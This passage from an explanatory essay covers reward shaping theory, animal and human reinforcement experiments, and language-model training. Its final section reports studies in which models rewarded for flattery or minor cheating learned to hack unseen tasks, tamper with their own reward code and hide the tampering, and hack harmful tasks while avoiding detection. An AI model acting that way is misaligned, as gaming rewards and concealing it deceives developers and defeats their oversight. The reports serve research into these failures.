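The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After T steps, all that remains is γᵀ times the potential of the last state, minus Φ(s₀). If the episode goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero. If the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, the term is exactly zero. In both cases

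shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The amount subtracted depends only on where the learner started, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, since one that falls 0.1 short of the best possible return without shaping also falls 0.1 short with it.

A learner can be rewarded for a step thousands of times and still end up with no added preference for it. Someone who saw only the arrivals at W, each followed by a reward of 0.9, would use the law of effect to predict a growing attachment to W. The learner also receives a penalty for leaving W, which cancels the reward. But the law still has a problem, because the penalty applies equally to the step from W to the goal, which the trained learner keeps taking. To predict whether the reward at W will have a lasting effect, one has to add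 up everything that follows it under each policy.

The trained learner still goes to W because the only route to the goal runs through it, and the shaping gives it no extra reason to go there. If a task has two equally good routes, both remain optimal, but the shaping may influence which one the learner settles on.

### How far the theorem's converse reaches

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from a positive linear transformation of the task's rewards, which is harmless, any change that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy optimal, "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. This means that each such change does damage in some task, but not necessarily in every task. For example, a bonus of 0.5 for each arrival at W isn't potential-based, but it is safe in this task because finishing is then worth 4.1 and circling only 2.63. The engineer had to know the layout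 of the task and the value of the goal to be sure of that, which isn't necessary with a potential-based reward.

Later work has described which other reward changes are safe when more is known about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward transformations that preserve a given task's optimal policies. Forbes and colleagues proved that, outside trivial cases, some safe extra rewards have no potential-based form. With a potential, the total extra reward can't depend on what the learner does. They showed that the total can depend on the learner's actions and still be safe, as long as the extra reward never makes an inferior action look better than an optimal one.

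### Shaping as a first guess

Potential-based shaping is closely related to setting the initial Q-values in Q-learning, which involves no rewards. Q-learning is a standard method that keeps a table of Q-values, each estimating the return that follows an action in a given state. After each step, the learner adds the reward to the discounted Q-value of the best action in the new state, and moves its old estimate towards that sum.

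Wiewiora (2003) compared two such learners in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. In the three-state task, suppose the first learner's Q-values all start at 0 and it receives the shaping rewards. The second receives no shaping, but its Q-values start at the potentials, 1 for both actions at W and 0 for the action at S. When the first learner steps from S to W, it receives a shaping reward of 0.9 and its Q-values at W are 0, so its target is 0.9. The second receives no reward, but its Q-values at W are 1, so its target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and it makes the same correction. Wiewiora proved that the corrections stay the same for as long as the two learners have the same experiences, so their Q-values for every action in a state s always differ by exactly Φ(s). A learner that chooses actions by comparing their Q-values, as nearly all do, therefore behaves identically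 in the two cases.

For these learners, a potential-based reward works like an initial estimate of which states are promising, which experience then corrects. But experience keeps confirming the fixed bonus at W, because W still gives a reward of 1 however long the learner trains.

Wiewiora's proof of the equivalence covers only learners that keep a table of values. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against extending it without qualification to neural networks, or to learners whose choices depend on the absolute size of their estimates. The basic theorem about optimal policies doesn't have this restriction, because it concerns the task and its rewards, not the method of learning.

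### Final states and changing potentials

The telescoping proof requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends, which is easy to get wrong. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) describes a task with two possible endings, one with a reward of 100 and the other with no reward. The engineer has given them potentials of 10 and 1,000 respectively. If the starting state has a potential of 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the learner receives 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109 for reaching the good goal and 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 for reaching the worthless one. Normally, a state's potential is subtracted from the learner's reward when it leaves that state, but the learner never leaves a final state. Grześ concluded that every final state needs a potential of zero.

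Müller and Kudenko (2025) state in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the rule also applies when the software cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. Without the rule, a learner that was at W when time ran out in the three-state task would keep its 0.9.

Engineers may also want to improve the potential while the learner is training. The original proof assumed that a state's potential never changes. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) removed that assumption. The sum still telescopes if the software deducts the same potential when the learner leaves a state that it credited on arrival. If it instead credits a potential of 2 on each arrival at W and deducts only 1 on each departure, every lap earns 1.8 and loses 0.9 in discounted terms, so the learner again gains reward by circling.

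This mismatch can easily occur because many systems store past steps and train on them again later. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two cases. If the software updates the potential for the arrival half of a stored step but not the departure half, the proof fails. If it recalculates both halves with the current potential, each version of the task has the same optimal policies as the original. But the learner then trains on a series of slightly different tasks, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn well as the rewards change.

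### Before the learner reaches the optimum

All of these guarantees concern which policies are best. They don't cover how the learner behaves while learning or how long it takes to find a good policy, even though the extra rewards were added to shorten that time.

In theory, the ideal potential for a state is the return that the best policy would earn from that state. In the three-state task, that is 4 at W and 3.6 at S. With these potentials, the step from S to W earns 0.9 × 4 − 3.6 = 0, the step from W to G earns 4 − 4 = 0, and the step back from W to S earns 0.9 × 3.6 − 4 = −0.76. The learner no longer needs to look ahead, since a step is a mistake exactly when it earns less than zero. An engineer who already knew these values would not need to train the learner, so Ng and colleagues used a rough estimate in their experiments. Their learner had to cross a grid in which each move went in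 the intended direction about 80% of the time, so they based the potential on the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Learners with this potential, or with half of it, improved faster than a learner without shaping.

Even the ideal potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko gave it to Q-learners crossing a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the initial Q-values. A learner that started with them all at 0 quickly found short routes, but learners that started at 1 or −1 still hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps. If the Q-values start too high, every action turns out worse than estimated, and the learner has to try all of them, perhaps several times. If they start too low, even a mistake turns out better than estimated, so the learner may keep repeating whichever mistake it tried first. All of these learners had the same rewards and the same optimal policy, but halfway through the experiment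 they would have behaved very differently.

Forbes and colleagues found a similar gap in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that a learner exploring at random scores almost nothing. Researchers commonly add a novelty bonus, which rewards the learner for reaching unfamiliar parts of the game. This helps, but it also teaches some learners to seek out danger, a habit researchers call "dancing with skulls". Forbes and colleagues tested three earlier methods for using such a bonus without changing the optimal policy. None of them did better than the plain novelty bonus, which can change the optimal policy.

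One of the three methods gives the bonus as usual, then cancels it with a deduction on the last step. Because of discounting, the deduction must be larger than the bonus. At a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from a thousand steps earlier requires a deduction of about 23,000. Deductions that large probably make learning difficult in long games. Forbes and colleagues proposed a method that keeps the bonus unless, by the learner's own estimates, it would change which action is best. They report that this worked better than the plain bonus, but its protection depends on the accuracy of those estimates, which are likely to be poor early in training.

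The guarantee is most useful when the guidance is easy to get but unreliable. Müller and Kudenko (2026) showed pairs of images from simulated robot tasks to a small vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, and asked it which image was closer to the goal. They trained a network on its answers and used the network's output as a potential. Errors in a potential can slow the learner down but can't change which behaviour is best, as they could if the same output were used as the reward itself. They report that the guidance reduced the number of attempts the robots needed, even though the model's answers were often less accurate than a larger model's.

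### Extra rewards for language models

Developers of language models add rewards for the format, length and intermediate steps of an answer. Few of these rewards are potential-based, and potential-based shaping would make no difference under GRPO, the most common training method. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, so all of them start from the same state. With no discounting, potential-based shaping lowers every answer's total reward by the potential of the prompt. The group average falls by the same amount, so every advantage stays the same. Such shaping can help only if the software assigns credit separately to the parts of an answer.

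The theorem also doesn't apply when developers replace the task's reward instead of adding to it. Bahrpeyma puts reinforcement learning from human feedback in this category when a model trained on people's preferences supplies the whole reward. This leaves no separate task reward for the shaping to preserve, so developers have to check the result against human judgement or some other outside measure.

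Format rewards are simple bonuses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, earned rewards for correct answers and also for putting its reasoning between set markers. The model can collect such a bonus only once per answer, so it can't gain more by repeating the step. But even a small bonus can have a large effect. Suppose the format reward is 0.1 and the model writes eight answers to a hard problem, all of them wrong but four in the right format. The average reward is 0.05 and so is the standard deviation, which gives the well-formatted answers an advantage of 1 and the others −1. The advantages would be the same if there were no format reward and half of the answers were correct. On problems that the model can't solve, a small bonus may therefore determine the entire update. Once every answer has the right format, the bonus has no further effect, although the model will probably keep using the format.

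Length penalties deliberately change which answer scores best. The ByteDance system described in *DAPO* scored a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1, then subtracted a penalty that grew from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480. A right answer of 18,432 tokens scored 0.5, while a right answer half as long scored 1. Adding the penalty raised the system's accuracy on competition mathematics from 38% to 41%. This gain is modest, and it was measured in only one system, with changes added one after another in a single order.

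Rewards for individual steps of reasoning most closely resemble the bicycle example. A language model can't return to an earlier state, because its text gets longer with every token, but it can still collect the same kind of bonus repeatedly. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, studied training in which a second model scored each step of a solution. They found that a language model could raise its total by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. One of their remedies was to reward each step by the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. Most of the terms in the sum then cancel, as they do with a potential, so padding no longer accumulates reward.

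Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argued against adding up step scores. They valued each point in a solution by the lowest score among the remaining steps, so extra good steps couldn't raise the value and a single bad one would lower it. When they used the sum, training collapsed almost immediately. When they used the minimum, the models reached about the same accuracy as models trained on verified final answers, in roughly 30% of the training steps. Their best model used step scores and, for a tenth of the problems, verified answers as well.

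## Experiments on animals and people

Psychologists have no update formula, so they must infer from behaviour how a reward affects an animal or a person. They first studied recurrence, the easiest of the three predictions to test, and later adapted the same methods to study spread and motive.

### Recurrence, and what happens when the food stops

Thorndike shut hungry cats in a slatted box with food outside and timed their escapes. In one version, the door opened when the cat pulled a wire loop. One cat took 160 seconds on its first trial, 30 on its second and 90 on its third, and by the twenty-fourth it took 7. The useless clawing and squeezing gradually dropped out. Thorndike thought this slow, uneven improvement ruled out insight, because a cat that had suddenly understood the loop would have escaped quickly on every later trial.

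The escape times show that the behaviour recurred, but not that the food was responsible, since the cats were also getting practice. One way to check is to stop the food and leave everything else the same. Epstein (1980), in *Resurgence of Responding after Cessation of Response Independent Reinforcement*, describes two pigeons that saw a dot of light paired with food. The first bird began pecking the dot on the 6th pairing and settled at about 250 pecks a minute. The second began on the 23rd and settled at about 450. When the dot appeared without food, both kept pecking fast at first. The first bird had nearly stopped after seven sessions and the second after two, and from then on they pecked only 5 to 15 times a minute.

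Extinction, the decline of a behaviour after its reward stops, is easy to mistake for forgetting if the learner is observed only where the reward stopped. In *Renewal After the Extinction of Free Operant Behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) taught rats to press a lever for food in one chamber, then stopped the food in a second chamber. The rats gave up pressing there, but started again when they were returned to the first chamber or moved to a third. They had apparently learned that pressing produced no food in the second chamber, and this carried over to other chambers less than what they had first learned.

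How long a behaviour survives without reward also depends on how consistently it was rewarded before. According to *Schedules of Reinforcement* (2015), Skinner came to this subject by accident when he was running out of homemade food pellets one Saturday afternoon and wondered why he had to reward every press. This led him to a schedule that rewarded a press only after a minute had passed. Experimenters later found that animals fed for only some responses usually persist much longer after the food stops than animals fed for every response. This is hard to reconcile with the popular version of the law of effect, which suggests that more reward should make behaviour last longer.

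An obvious explanation is that the first group takes longer to notice the change. If a rat has been getting food on a random 10% of its presses, any given run of 20 presses has a 12% chance of earning nothing, so 20 failures in a row are not unusual. A rat that has been getting food on every press has never experienced even one failure.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. Theios (1962), in *The Partial Reinforcement Effect Sustained through Blocks of Continuous Reinforcement*, gave rats food on some of their runs down an alley and then on every run for a while. When he stopped the food, these rats should have noticed as quickly as rats that had always received it, but they kept running for longer. The psychologist E. J. Capaldi suggested that a rat that gets no food on one run and food on the next has been rewarded for running just after an unrewarded run. When the food stops altogether,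 the rat is again running just after an unrewarded run, as it was when it earned food in training. If Capaldi is right, persistence is a form of spread, in which the behaviour survives the loss of reward to the extent that losing the reward resembles something that happened in training.

### How far a trained response spreads

The persistence that intermittent reward produces also helped experimenters measure how far training spreads to new stimuli. To find out how a pigeon responds to a new colour, they have to test it without food, since food would train the bird on that colour too. But testing without food is extinction, and a bird used to food for every peck might stop before the test is over. Shepard (1987) wrote that reliable measurements came only in the middle of the twentieth century, when Guttman and Kalish used Skinner's intermittent rewards.

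Guttman and Kalish (1956), in *Discriminability and Stimulus Generalization*, occasionally rewarded pigeons with food for pecking a key lit with yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres. They then stopped the food and showed the birds 11 wavelengths from 490 to 610 nanometres, each several times in random order. The birds pecked most at 550 and less at wavelengths further away. Psychologists call the curve of pecking against wavelength a generalisation gradient.

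The curve was lopsided: the birds pecked more at 560 nanometres than at 540, though both are 10 nanometres from the training colour, and they pecked about as much at 570 as at 540. Blough points out in *Experimental Measurement and Computation of Similarity* that wavelength may not match similarity as a pigeon sees it. A single curve can't show what does match it, because if similarity to the training colour is defined by how much the bird pecks, then birds peck more at similar colours by definition.

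Guttman and Kalish had also trained birds on other colours, which allowed Shepard to avoid this circularity. He noticed that the curves were all rather flat around 570 nanometres. When he redrew the wavelength scale with the points around 570 closer together, and made smaller adjustments elsewhere, five curves took on nearly the same shape. This works only if a single scale of similarity underlies all the curves, and that scale should also predict how far a response will spread from a colour not yet used in training. Later experimenters measured colour similarity in pigeons without using generalisation. One team recorded the electrical response of the retina to stripes of alternating colour, and another experimenter tested how well birds could tell pairs of colours apart. Similarly, an engineer can calculate the feature overlap that determines spread in a simple learner before running the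 test.

Gradients like these are widespread. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed evidence from animals as different as insects, fish and birds, and concluded that the patterns are largely the same across groups. But animals don't always respond most strongly to the situation in which they earned their reward. *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat* describes rats that learned to approach a panel of a certain length, then responded more strongly to one twice as long. A simple learner with length as its only feature would do the same, because doubling the feature doubles the change in its logit.

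A learner's later behaviour also depends on what went unrewarded. *Searching for nothing* describes an experiment by Jenkins and Harrison in which pigeons received food for responding during a 1,000-hertz tone and none when the tone was off. They later responded less the further a new tone was from 1,000 hertz. Other birds heard the tone throughout training, and they responded about equally to every tone. Both groups had earned food for the same response to the same tone, but only the first had a reason to pay attention to it. Similarly, if a dog has only ever earned biscuits on a blue mat, its owner can't tell whether the mat matters to the dog until the mat is removed.

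Unrewarded colours can also move the peak of the curve. Hanson (1959), in *Effects of Discrimination Training on Stimulus Generalization*, gave pigeons food for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres and none for pecking at a slightly longer wavelength. Afterwards they pecked most at around 540 nanometres, a colour for which they had never received food. People show this peak shift too, at least until they find a rule. Livesey and McLaren (2009) trained people to tell two stimuli apart and then tested them on a wider range. Responses showed a peak shift at first, but later in the test they rose steadily across the whole range, as expected if people had worked out which direction mattered. People who showed the early peak tended to be unable to describe the difference between the stimuli.

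Psychologists long argued about whether people generalise by similarity or by rules. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024), in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, report that models combining the two have largely settled the argument. In one such model, a learner considers many possible rules at once and gives more weight to narrower ones that fit its examples. The closer a new case is to those examples, the more of the rules cover it, so the learner generalises less as cases get more distant, much as if it were judging by similarity. But a learner that settles on a single rule can start responding to cases that look nothing like its training, which makes it harder to predict how far a learned behaviour will spread.

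### Options that nobody has tried

Rewards can also change how people treat things they have never encountered. Gershman and Niv (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, had 14 students play farmers on six imaginary planets. On each of 60 trials per planet, a student saw a picture of a crop, rated a "gut feeling" about whether it would produce a reward, and then found out whether it did. Most crops tended to produce rewards on some planets, but few did on others. New crops kept appearing, and students rated them higher on first appearance when earlier crops on that planet had produced a higher average reward.

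When the students had to choose between two crops, they picked the better one 68% of the time, so they were learning about individual crops as well as the planet. Gershman and Niv also considered a simpler explanation, in which the planet acts as one more feature and gets a share of the credit for each reward. A learner like that would never rate a new crop above the planet's average, which didn't fit the students' ratings.

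The second experiment replaced ratings with choices. Fifteen students chose between a changing crop and a reference crop, which they knew would produce a reward half the time. Every changing crop produced a reward 75% of the time on six fertile planets and 25% of the time on six infertile ones. The students were again more likely to try a new crop where earlier crops had done well. They were also optimistic about new crops, choosing them more than 40% of the time even when earlier ones had produced a reward on only 20% of trials.

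In potential-based shaping, the designer's guess about a state can serve as the learner's starting estimate, whereas the students seem to have formed their own starting estimates from experience. The samples were small, and Gershman and Niv acknowledge that a model based on comparing crops with remembered examples could make the same predictions if it were free to measure similarity in any way. But the students could not have known from the pictures alone that a new crop was likely to be profitable. They were generalising from what they believed the crops had in common, and an observer who didn't know about the planets would have predicted their choices badly.

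### Does the rat press in order to get the food?

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing because it expects food. Or, as Thorndike thought, past food may have strengthened the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, with no expectation involved. Both accounts predict that the rat will press again tomorrow. But if the rat stops wanting the food before it next sees the lever, only the first account predicts that it will press less.

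In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981), rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters fed the rats one of the two kinds and injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill, so that they learned to refuse that kind. When the rats had the lever again, pressing it no longer produced food. Rats that had learned to refuse the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had learned to refuse the free ones.

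The result is informative because the rats got no food in the last stage. If pressing had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned during the test that it now led to something nasty, and Thorndike's law would explain the drop. Without food, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces this pellet, and that this pellet is bad. The free pellets control for the general effects of illness, since both groups had been sick. This is good evidence that the rats pressed at least partly to get the food. It was probably not their only reason, because they still pressed to some extent when they would no longer eat the pellets.

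More training can make an animal's behaviour depend less on whether it still wants the reward. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, let some rats earn food with 100 presses and others with 500 before making the food unappealing to them. The rats with 100 presses then pressed less, but the rats with 500, which had earned more food, did not. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it changes with the value of its outcome and habitual if it doesn't.

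The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of training. In *The Effect of the Instrumental Training Contingency on Susceptibility to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) compared rats that earned food for a certain number of presses with rats whose presses earned food only after some time had passed. Pressing faster brings more food under the first schedule but hardly any more under the second. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the first group, so an observer can't infer a rat's motive from the number of rewards it has received.

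Habits have been hard to produce in people in the laboratory. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A Specific Role for Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum in Human Habit Learning*, trained people to press buttons for snacks and then let them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. After one day of training, people pressed less for that snack, but after three days they did not. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, ran five experiments, and longer training did not make people's behaviour habitual in any of them. The effect of long training is better established in rats than in people, who may work out what the experimenter is doing.

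### Repetition without reward

Habits might form because hundreds of rewards stamp the response in, as Thorndike supposed. Another possibility is that the rat has simply repeated the response hundreds of times. Thorndike's early theory included a "law of exercise", under which mere use strengthens a connection, but he later gave it up. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) revived the idea in *Habits without Values*. In a simple version, each action has a habit strength H in each situation, and every time the animal takes the action

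H increases by α(1 − H)

with no term for reward. Starting from zero, H is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ after n repetitions. If α is 0.01, that comes to 0.63 after 100 repetitions and 0.99 after 500. The step size is only an illustration, but it shows how a rat could shift from goal to habit while the food did nothing except keep it at the lever.

Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic Action Prediction Errors Serve as a Value-Free Teaching Signal*, found a signal in the brains of mice that could drive this kind of learning. The mice had to go left or right depending on the sound they heard. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, is best known for tracking the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, the researchers found dopamine activity that instead tracked how far a mouse's movement departed from the movement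 its past behaviour predicted. When they manipulated this activity, they found that it strengthened links between sounds and movements regardless of value.

Their simulations suggest that such a signal couldn't teach a mouse which way to go, because it would strengthen wrong choices as readily as right ones. Reward has to establish the right choice first, and then repetition can make it stable. If so, both sides of the old argument are partly right, because reward determines which behaviour the animal repeats, but some of the strengthening comes from the repetition. Supervised fine-tuning is similar in that it also makes a given output more probable without scoring it.

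### Responses that food cannot easily train

According to Meehl's Weak Law, a reinforcer for one response will work on others the animal can learn. Thorndike had already seen a possible exception. He let some cats out of the box whenever they licked or scratched themselves. They learned to do it, but the lick or scratch shrank to a slight movement. In *Reinforcement and the Organization of Behavior in Golden Hamsters* (Shettleworth, 1975), food greatly increased digging and rearing up but had little effect on face-washing or scent-marking. This may not refute Meehl's law, because he would have wanted independent evidence that a hamster can learn to wash its face on cue. But it does mean that a reinforcer can work on one response and fail on another that the animal performs every day.

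Even a well-trained response may not last. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, ran a business that trained animals for shows and advertising. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described pigs that learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank for food. The pigs were quick at first, but over weeks they began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. One needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. A raccoon with two coins rubbed them together for minutes instead of letting go. The animals were treating the coins as their species treats food, which the Brelands called instinctive drift. Their evidence is trainers' anecdotes, with no control groups, but the behaviour is striking because the animals were hungry and it delayed their food.

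David and Harriet Williams (1969) reported a cleaner case in *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*. A key lit up for a few seconds and then food arrived, unless the bird had pecked the key. The pigeons pecked anyway and lost many meals. Pigeons peck at things that signal food, so some of the pecking in Epstein's experiment may have come from the pairing of dot and food, and not from any reward for pecking. Even when food regularly follows a behaviour, it may not be maintaining that behaviour through the law of effect, since the Williamses' pigeons kept pecking although food never followed a peck.

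Which cue an animal learns to avoid also depends on the kind of outcome that follows. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning*, gave rats flavoured water and arranged for each lick to set off a flash and a click. They then made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks. Afterwards, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but drank plain water with the flash and click. The shocked rats did the reverse. All the rats had experienced both cues before the unpleasant outcome, so closeness in time can't explain the difference. The experiment used punishments, so it tests Thorndike's claim about discomfort but not his claim about reward.

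Garcia's work also showed that rats can connect a taste with illness that begins an hour later, although Thorndike expected that a cat would never learn if the door took 500 seconds to open. Before the experiment begins, a rat is already inclined to attribute sickness to food and pain to sights and sounds, which is usually right in the wild. This bias in credit assignment also makes the devaluation test possible, since the experimenters rely on the rat to attribute its illness to the pellet.

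### Rewards that reduce the behaviour

The best-known challenge to the popular claim about reward is *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (Lepper, Greene and Nisbett, 1973), a study of 51 nursery school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. One group drew for a promised "Good Player" certificate, a second received the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and a third got nothing. A week or two later, the pens were out during free play with no certificates on offer. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 18% for the surprise group and 17% for the group with no award.

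The certificate itself is unlikely to explain why the promised group and the surprise group behaved differently later. Both drew and then received it, so the law of effect would predict the same result for both. The groups differed in what the children believed while they were drawing. Lepper and colleagues suggested that a child who draws for a prize comes to think of drawing as something one does for prizes, an explanation they called overjustification. A simpler account is that the promise had become part of the situation, and the children drew less when it was missing. But they should then have fallen back to the level of the children who got nothing, and they fell to about half that level.

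Whether this happens in general has been in dispute for decades. Cameron and Pierce (1994), in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation*, pooled 96 experiments and concluded that rewards don't usually reduce people's interest. They found that praise increased it, and that harm was limited to expected, tangible rewards for merely doing a task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* and found much more harm. They measured it in standard deviations of how much people chose to do the task once the rewards had stopped:

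| Type of reward | Effect on later free choice |
|---|---|
| For taking part | −0.40 |
| For finishing the task | −0.36 |
| For doing it well | −0.28 |
| Praise | +0.33 |

An effect of −0.40 puts the average rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of people who received no reward. Rewards had smaller effects on how interesting people said the task was.

Deci and colleagues attributed the disagreement to method, objecting that Cameron and Pierce had included dull tasks, in which people had no interest to lose, and had averaged over conditions that should have stayed separate. Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron (1999) replied in *Effects of Reward on Intrinsic Motivation* that the effect depends on what a reward conveys about the task. They argued that a reward for meeting a specific, high standard can increase interest because it suggests that the task matters to the person or to society,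 while a reward for minimal performance suggests that the task is trivial. In *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) ran a new analysis that separated dull tasks from interesting ones. Rewards increased later free choice of dull tasks. They reduced free choice of interesting tasks when the rewards were tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance. Deci and colleagues answered that the claim of undermining had always been limited to interesting tasks.

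Both sides find that a promised prize for simply doing something enjoyable makes people do less of it later, and that praise makes them do more. They disagree about prizes for doing well, and about how much these effects matter in schools and workplaces, where many tasks are dull. Most of the experiments involved one short session of reward, whereas the law of effect concerns behaviour over many sessions. Still, the experiments show that knowing what reward a person received isn't enough to predict whether they will later do the activity more or less.

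### From animals to networks

Some of these results, such as extinction, depend on features that a network lacks. A rat stops pressing a lever when the presses no longer bring food. But when all of a language model's answers earn zero reward, GRPO leaves the model unchanged, and so, on average, does REINFORCE with any fixed baseline. A network loses a behaviour when training penalises it or rewards an alternative, or as a side effect of other training. A developer therefore shouldn't expect a bad habit to fade just because it is no longer rewarded.

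The particular constraints don't carry over to language models either. Evolution prepared rats to associate illness with food, but a language model gets its prior from pretraining text, so a developer can't use results from hamsters to predict which behaviours will be hard to teach a model. Developers still have the same reason to check how well a reward works on each behaviour, because one that works well on one behaviour may do little for another.

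Networks are easier to study in one respect. Every unrewarded test changes a pigeon slightly, so Guttman and Kalish altered the behaviour they were measuring. With a network, an experimenter can hold the weights fixed, run the same test thousands of times, and give different rewards to exact copies, which nobody can do with a child who has already drawn for a certificate.

The devaluation test is the hardest to transfer to language models. Adams and Dickinson used illness to change what a pellet was worth to the rat, without giving it any hint about whether to press the lever. A developer can change a model's reward function after training, but if the weights are fixed, the change can affect the model's behaviour only through something the model reads. If the developer tells the model that passing a test no longer counts and the model stops trying to pass, it may have been pursuing the reward,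 or it may be taking the statement as an instruction, as its training encourages it to do. The same change in behaviour is therefore better evidence of motive in a rat than in a language model.

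## Language-model experiments: does a rewarded behaviour spread to other tasks?

To find out how far a reward's effects spread in a language model, experimenters use much the same design as Guttman and Kalish used with pigeons. They reward a behaviour on some tasks, then hold the weights fixed and count how often the model does it on tasks where it was never rewarded. Most of these experiments reward bad behaviour, usually reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, such as getting a program to pass its tests without solving the problem. Developers can reward this by accident if a test is flawed, so they need to know what else a model learns when that happens.

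A model may also change after training for reasons that have nothing to do with the rewarded behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that one of their models lied more on an honesty test after they rewarded it for hacking, but lying also rose after reinforcement learning on ordinary bug-fixing tasks. The best control is therefore a copy of the model trained on the same tasks for the same amount of time, without rewarding the behaviour. Several experiments compare the trained model only with the model before training, so they can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of more training.

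Many of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so the model imitates written examples of the behaviour. The examples may also teach it a tone or an attitude, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about reward.

### From flattery to tampering

In 2024, researchers ran one of the earliest tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They wrote eight sets of multiple-choice tasks in which a dishonest or unhelpful answer could score best, trained the model on four sets and held back the other four. In one training set, the model scored well by agreeing with the user's stated opinion. The researchers used expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes five answers to each prompt and then trains on the highest-scoring one. After 15 rounds, the model chose dishonest or unhelpful answers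 2.6 times as often as before on the four sets it had never trained on, though the increase ranged from 1 to 19 percentage points across those sets.

In a companion experiment, the researchers trained the model to imitate written examples of hacking. As controls, they trained other copies on examples of good behaviour, and in most settings these copies also hacked more than the original model. The copies trained on hacking examples hacked 1.3 to 2 times as much as the strongest control. Some of the 2.6-fold rise under expert iteration may therefore have come from training in general, because that experiment compared the trained model only with the model before training.

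The researchers also trained a copy on flattering answers alone. That copy then hacked more on all the other sets except the two that seemed least like flattery, which involved choosing between pieces of code and handling email.

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether rewarding a model for minor cheating could lead it to tamper with its own reward. They used reinforcement learning on a series of tasks that gave the model chances to cheat. The first rewarded it for echoing a user's political views, and later ones rewarded more serious cheating, such as altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. In a final task, on which the model was never trained, it had access to a copy of its own training code, including the part that calculated its reward. According to *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), the model tampered with the reward in 45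 of 32,768 trials and hid the tampering in seven of them. A control model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, compared with about 137 times expected at the first model's rate.

So something in the series of tasks caused the tampering, but the control can't show which part. Flattery seems to have contributed, because when the researchers trained the model to stop flattering, tampering fell substantially, though not to zero. The researchers also made tampering easier than it would normally be by telling the model that it was in training and giving it a private space to plan in.

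Rewarding small offences made a serious one more likely in Anthropic's model, while the control had a perfect record. But models can also learn to cheat without this kind of training. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two public OpenAI models, could learn to game their tasks just by reflecting repeatedly on their earlier attempts within a single prompt.

### From one way of cheating to another

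More recent experiments test whether a model that learns some ways of cheating will also use others. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate conversations in which an assistant exploits a stated scoring rule. For example, if a thank-you note earns points for words like "grateful", the assistant fills the note with them. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models then hacked unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones and ones where the hack was more serious.

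A larger set of 8,993 tasks, all written by a language model, varies in how much harm a hack does and whether anyone is checking for it. Each task states how the software will calculate the score and that the hack is forbidden. Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate high-scoring answers to about 750 tasks in which hacking did only minor harm. On tasks where hacking did serious harm, such as starting a fire to earn points for detecting one, the model's successful hacking rate then rose from 28% to 78%. In another version, the training tasks had no oversight, so the model never practised avoiding detection. Hacking still rose from 23% to 50% on serious-harm tasks where the model also had to avoid being caught.

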